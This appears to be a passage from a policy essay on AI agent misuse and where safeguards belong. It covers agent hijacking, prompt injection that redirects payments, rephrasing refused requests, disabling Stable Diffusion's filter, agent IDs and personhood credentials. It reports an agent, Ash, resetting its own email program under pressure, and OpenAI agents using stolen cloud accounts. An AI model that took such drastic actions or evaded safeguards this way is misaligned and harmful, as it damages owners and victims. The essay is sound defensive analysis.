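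In the best-documented case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset its email program and lost access to its own mail.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of agents failing and didn't try to measure how often it happens. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which is not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An owner who followed that advice would be safer, but an agent that answers email has to deal with strangers.

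The agents had much more trouble getting accounts than giving them away. They needed a lot of human help to set up their email addresses, and they kept asking for instructions even when told to act alone. By July, agents in AISI's test were creating their own identities on GitHub. Models had improved in the meantime, but the email service and GitHub may also have had different sign-up checks.

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains accounts that, like other stolen accounts, have already passed identity checks and have a history that a new account lacks. The agent may also give the attacker access to a dozen services, rather than the one that an ordinary stolen password opens, and to private messages that show how its owner writes.

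Spending limits reduce the loss to each victim but not the number of victims. If an attacker hijacked 1,000 agents, each with a limit of $100 a month at one provider, the attacker could spend up to $100,000 there in a month. No single owner would lose much, and some might not notice. Such small thefts are worthwhile if AI agents carry them out.

### A weaker barrier or a better record?

The card schemes mostly restore the barrier to misuse. AP2 doesn't give a bank account to a scammer who lacks one, and a bank can learn more about a purchase from a signed mandate than from a stolen card number. Mastercard says its scheme also lets the bank that issued the card see agents, which should help the bank spot new kinds of fraud.

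But a record proves only that the user gave permission. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* points out that a mandate can be validly signed and still not match what anyone wanted, because prompt injection changes the agent's decision before it reaches the payment system. If the ticket agent buys $140 of worthless tickets from a fake seller, every signature will be valid. The record might even count against the fan, because a bank that refunds only unauthorised payments could cite the mandate as proof that the fan authorised this one.

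Stablecoin payments and temporary accounts weaken the barrier, since a user may never have to show who they are. So far they mostly provide things that were already cheap and easy to get, such as a little data or an hour of web hosting. Fraudsters have more trouble finding a way to receive and keep victims' money, and these tools help less with that. Most victims still keep their money in a bank, which may stop the payment. If millions of people gave their agents stablecoins to spend, more of that money would be within a fraudster's reach, with no bank to question the transfer.

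Websites also lose one of their simplest defences, which is to turn away anything that looks automated. A shop that expected only human customers could do this and lose almost no sales. Once real customers send agents, the shop has to let some of them in, and it can no longer infer much about a visitor's honesty from whether the visitor is human. Cloudflare's Papper expects websites to treat unidentified agents as they treat people who hide their location, by asking for more proof without assuming they are criminals. That works only if shops are willing to lose the sales from agents that can't provide the proof.

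## Should safeguards sit on the model or on the infrastructure?

An AI company can try to prevent misuse upstream, at the model, by training it to refuse harmful requests, checking who its customers are or not releasing the model at all. Banks, websites, telephone companies and DNA sellers can act downstream, at the points where a misuser needs something other than the model. Hardly anyone wants only one kind of safeguard, but money and political attention are limited, and the two kinds put the burden on different people.

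### The case for acting downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for downstream defences in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They mainly argue that a model lacks information about how people will use its output. Suppose an attacker who wants to break into a company by email asks a model, in separate requests, to summarise employees' social media profiles, pick out people who share a lot about themselves, and write one of them a friendly message. A marketing department might make the same requests. The harmful purpose exists only in the attacker's program, which combines the answers.

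A developer could give the model more context, for example by letting it read the user's files and messages. But the model would then have access to far more private data than its task requires, and thieves would have another place to steal it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual misusers. They think refusals can also hurt defenders, since a company can't use a model to find flaws in its own software if the model refuses to look for them.

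Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is mostly about nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such material, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, lagged by around six months to a year in the past. He also concludes that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, so defenders have to concentrate on the effects of misuse.

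If a government relies on restricting models, one discovery that makes them much cheaper to train could defeat the policy. The defences at email providers, banks, hospitals and DNA sellers don't all depend on a single barrier. Some of them clearly work. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it.

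Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find ones that make it fail. For years, fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them, including attackers. Defenders gained more from them because defenders had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the development. But Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up.

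### Attackers don't have to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around it. They concede that this gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Defenders often do have to wait, so restricting a model for even a few months can help them a lot. If a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable software, and open-weight models catch up with the restricted model in six months, the restriction halves the time the hospital is exposed, provided the hospital uses those six months to work on the replacement.

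Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and want public money to help these institutions find their own weaknesses. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the original essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. He writes that if AI systems begin to improve themselves, they could quickly develop abilities that strain laws and governments. According to the Knight reply, he also argues that AI creates risks its own developers don't foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. A thousand hospitals would find it hard to build defences against an ability nobody expected. A developer can't restrict such an ability either, but it can test a finished model and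 delay the release if it finds one.

The approach Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience also depends partly on recovery. A bank can refund the victims of a new scam and adjust its checks, but nobody can undo the deaths from an epidemic. They therefore propose preventive measures for biology, including screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. A gap in those measures could be disastrous the first time somebody exploits it, so the case for restricting models is stronger in biology than in fraud.

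One improvement in the model behind AI agents can also weaken many defences at once. Suppose a misuse has to get past four barriers that each stop 80 per cent of the attempts that reach them. About 0.16 per cent of attempts get through all four ($0.2^4$). If better agents reduce each barrier's success rate to 60 per cent, about 2.6 per cent get through, or 16 times as many. Each barrier still stops most attempts, but its failure rate has doubled, and the four increases multiply.

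### A test for restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell say it is more reasonable to restrict what a model can do or who can use it when defences at later stages don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and there is a way to restrict misuse without losing much legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions, since there is little defence against one after launch and the harm would be large.

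They also propose comparing the harm that a restriction prevents with the benefit it destroys, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

$$\text{tradeoff} = \underbrace{\frac{N_m \times h}{N_u \times b}}_{\text{Value Ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{t \times e_m}{f \times e_u}}_{\text{Targetedness Ratio}}$$

There are $N_m$ misuses, which do an average harm of $h$ each, and $N_u$ legitimate uses, which bring an average benefit of $b$ each. The restriction catches a fraction $t$ of the misuses and, by mistake, a fraction $f$ of the legitimate uses. It removes a share $e_m$ of the harm from the misuses it catches and a share $e_u$ of the benefit from the legitimate uses it catches. The restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it removes when $\frac{N_m h t e_m}{N_u b f e_u}$ is above 1.

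If one request in 1,000 for a persuasive email comes from a scammer, and a scam email does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good, then a filter that blocks persuasive emails has a Value Ratio of about 0.02. An early OpenAI program for detecting AI-written text caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text. A scam filter with that accuracy would have a Targetedness Ratio of about 2.9. Multiplying the two ratios gives a tradeoff of about 0.06, which means the filter would destroy roughly 17 times as much value as it protected.

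If one in 100,000 requests to a drug-discovery program comes from a poisoner, and the average misuse does a million times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the Value Ratio is 10. Even this poor filter would then prevent harm about 29 times as large as the benefit it destroyed. That result depends almost entirely on the figure of a million, which is invented. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for catastrophic AI risks because there is no record of similar events to use in estimating the probabilities.

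For toxins, Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering the program only through an API, with a filter for highly toxic compounds and an approval process for researchers who need them. They think controls on chemicals and on companies that make them to order probably matter even more. So they disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about whether restrictions on the model are worth their drawbacks. Such restrictions work only while the developer keeps control of the model. For example, users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

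By this test, biology is the best candidate for restrictions on models. Phishing is a poor one, because the requests look innocent and later defences work fairly well. Hacking is harder to judge, since the potential harm is large but defenders need the same abilities.

### The US government's control over releases

In 2026 the US government applied safeguards at the model level. An executive order of 2 June set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

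The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, recounts these events and calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view in June, and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. Just Security points out that the order cites no existing law that would let the government license models, and expects courts to block a licensing scheme that lacks such a legal basis.

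The export controls fit Kapoor and Narayanan's description of an "extraordinary" intervention fairly well. They were based on anticipated harm, burdened a toolmaker instead of the people who might misuse the tool, and bypassed the normal rulemaking process. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy, which could let officials give political allies early access to a model and deny it to opponents. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

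The controls gave defenders little time to prepare for misuse. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, a delay that helps only defenders who can act within weeks. The controls also didn't cover other developers' open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments favour such measures because a president can impose them unilaterally. Resilience needs money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the federal government is bad at all of this.

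### Cheap retries

Upstream and downstream checks both let some attempts through, and an AI agent can simply try again. Suppose a check stops 90 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The chance of getting through the check at least once is 90 per cent after 22 attempts and 99 per cent after 44. An agent needs ten attempts on average, so if each one costs five cents, the check raises the average cost of getting through from five cents to 50.

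Real attempts often aren't independent. A second try with the same forged passport will probably fail too, but an agent may learn from the rejection and make a better forgery.

A provider can make retries costly by charging a deposit, imposing a delay, or demanding something scarce that becomes useless after a failure, such as a phone number in a country with strict SIM rules. It can also link the attempts to one another and block the person behind them. If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and costs the misuser a further $K$ when it fails, the average cost of a success is

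$$\frac{c + (1-p)K}{p}$$

If each attempt costs five cents and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and each rejection makes a $20 document worthless, a success costs about $180 on average. The document requirement raises the cost of a success without making the check more accurate. The risk of arrest has a similar effect on people within reach of the police.

Several checks in a row protect less than they seem to if a misuser can keep what they have already gained. If two checks each stop 90 per cent of attempts, a misuser who has to start again after every failure needs about 100 attempts on average, while one who keeps the account they opened at the first check needs only about ten attempts at each. Organisations can prevent this by warning one another, so that a misuser who fails the bank's check also loses their account at the telephone company.

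A user can rephrase a refused request until the model complies or the developer closes the account. With an open-weight model, the user can keep trying on their own computer, and no one else sees the failed attempts.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier lets a website recognise a returning agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that identifiers could also show people when they are dealing with a machine, and could connect an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deploys it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe a possible design in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each ID belongs to one instance of a system, roughly a single user's session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. The ID consists of a unique string and some attributes, such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to any agents the instance started.

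Their example of a telephone scam illustrates the process:

1. A user starts an agent, and the deployer gives it an ID and signs the ID with a cryptographic key.
2. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at other AI companies. Each gets its own ID, with a link back to the first agent.
3. A sub-agent presents its ID to a telephone company, which checks the signature and stores the ID with the record of each call.
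4. Victims complain, and the police follow the links from the call records to the first agent. With a warrant, if necessary, they ask its deployer who the user was.

Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably get the same answer from internet addresses, only more slowly.

The signature stops an attacker from inventing an ID in a deployer's name, but not from copying a genuine ID and attaching it to a different agent, so the deployer also has to tie each ID to its own agent's messages. The ID doesn't have to include the user's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) describes a system, much like car licence plates, in which an intermediary checks a user's legal identity and reveals it only when there is a good reason, such as a criminal investigation.

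The main weakness of agent IDs is that someone who runs an open-weight model to misuse it has no deployer to issue one. A telephone company could refuse agents without an ID or limit how many calls they make, but an agent could then pose as a human customer. IDs are therefore better for identifying honest agents than for catching dishonest ones. Chan and colleagues hoped to attract agents with separate channels that had simpler pages and higher usage limits. They warned in 2025 that this might have to happen soon, before agents learned to use websites built for people. Agents were opening GitHub accounts by July 2026, so much of that opportunity has probably passed.

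Someone misusing an agent can also borrow or steal an ID, or copy a conversation into a new session to get rid of its record of past incidents. A stolen ID could lead investigators to an innocent person. Even genuine IDs create a privacy problem, because a log of where an agent has been reveals a lot about its user.

An agent's ID could carry a certificate stating, for example, that a person reviews the agent's actions. How reliable a certificate is depends on the company that issues it. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them at all, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would work on a large scale.

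### Personhood credentials

A website could handle agents that pose as people by asking human visitors to prove they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else.

To enrol, a person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and provides evidence that depends on the physical world, for example by appearing in person or showing a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then puts one on their phone.

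When a website later requires proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also creates a pseudonym that stays the same on that website but is different on every other site. This lets the website refuse a second account, or keep out somebody it has banned, without learning who they are. Even if the website and the issuer worked together, they couldn't use the credential to trace the person from one site to another.

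Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person online. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. With five issuers and one account per credential, one person could open five accounts on a site. The cap on credentials also limits retries. If a check stops 90 per cent of attempts, a misuser with five credentials, each good for one attempt, would have about a 41 per cent chance of getting past it at least once ($1-0.9^5$).

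The design assumes that an AI system can't turn up in person and can't break the cryptography. The second assumption is less safe than it was in 2024, because AI models have since become good at finding weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Issuers would need to be able to replace an algorithm quickly.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, if websites don't limit how often each credential can be used. Workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. Scammers would probably find it easier to recruit people for this than as money mules, since no stolen money passes through the recruit's account. But if each recruit can verify five accounts, a propagandist who wants 10,000 needs 2,000 recruits, and more when their credentials expire.

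A dishonest issuer is more dangerous, because it could issue credentials to thousands of people who don't exist. The privacy protections would make these fake people hard to spot, and a state that runs influence operations might be an issuer. Scammers could also use a fake website to trick people into uploading their passports by claiming their credentials need renewal.

Requiring credentials to use websites would exclude some people. About 850 million people have no official identification, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Websites could keep basic services open to everyone and require a credential only for extra features, but the credential would then keep out fewer bots.

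Personhood credentials make it harder for one person to pose as many, so they are most useful against propaganda and mass sign-ups. They do much less against a scammer who needs only one convincing profile. A person could also use a credential to vouch for an AI agent and lose that ability if the agent misbehaved, but the website still wouldn't know whom to sue.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Who bears the cost | How misusers get around it | Privacy | Does it work against open-weight models? |
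|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for cloud computing | Cloud companies and their customers | Own hardware, stolen accounts, a less strict provider | The provider learns who its customers are | Only if the misuser rents computers |
| Agent identifiers | AI companies and the websites that check IDs | Run an agent privately and pose as a person | Logs can reveal a user's habits | Only if websites demand an ID and can spot agents |
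| Personhood credentials | Issuers, websites and everyone who enrols | Borrow, buy or steal credentials | Strong, if the design works | Yes, the limit is the same for any model |
| Payment controls | Banks, shops and customers whose payments they delay | Money mules, cryptocurrency | Banks examine more of their customers' payments | Yes, if the misuser needs to be paid |
| Liability for operators | People and businesses that run agents | Hide, or operate from abroad | Someone has to record who runs each agent | Yes, if the victim can find the operator |

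Many cloud companies already check their customers against the US government's list of restricted organisations, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest extending these checks to other likely misusers. The effect would depend on how much computing power the misuse needs. Rescorla notes that the cheapest models run on an ordinary laptop, while the most capable ones need specialised hardware. A cloud check would therefore do little to stop scam emails but could hinder a hacker who wants to run hundreds of copies of a strong model. It wouldn't stop a hacker who uses stolen cloud accounts, as OpenAI's agents did with other companies' servers.

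Payment controls have the best record. They badly damaged the trade in counterfeit software in 2011 and 2012, and they work the same way whatever model a criminal uses. New agent payment protocols could help banks by showing which purchases an agent made. But payment controls do nothing to stop spies and little to stop propagandists funded by a government.

Liability would mostly change the behaviour of careful people. A business that has to pay for the damage its agent causes has a reason to set spending limits and keep hijackers out. A deliberate misuser is already breaking the law and hopes not to get caught. The victim also has to identify the operator and prove that the agent caused the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor consider uncertainty about causation one of the main limits of liability, along with the risk of discouraging useful technology.

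Lawmakers can require an easily identified company to compensate victims before anyone finds the culprit. American law lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, so the financial industry bears most of the cost of such fraud and has a strong incentive to prevent it. A similar rule for AI agents could require the payment company to refund a victim and then try to recover the money from the operator. The company would have to know its customers' identities, and it would probably pass some of the cost on to honest customers.
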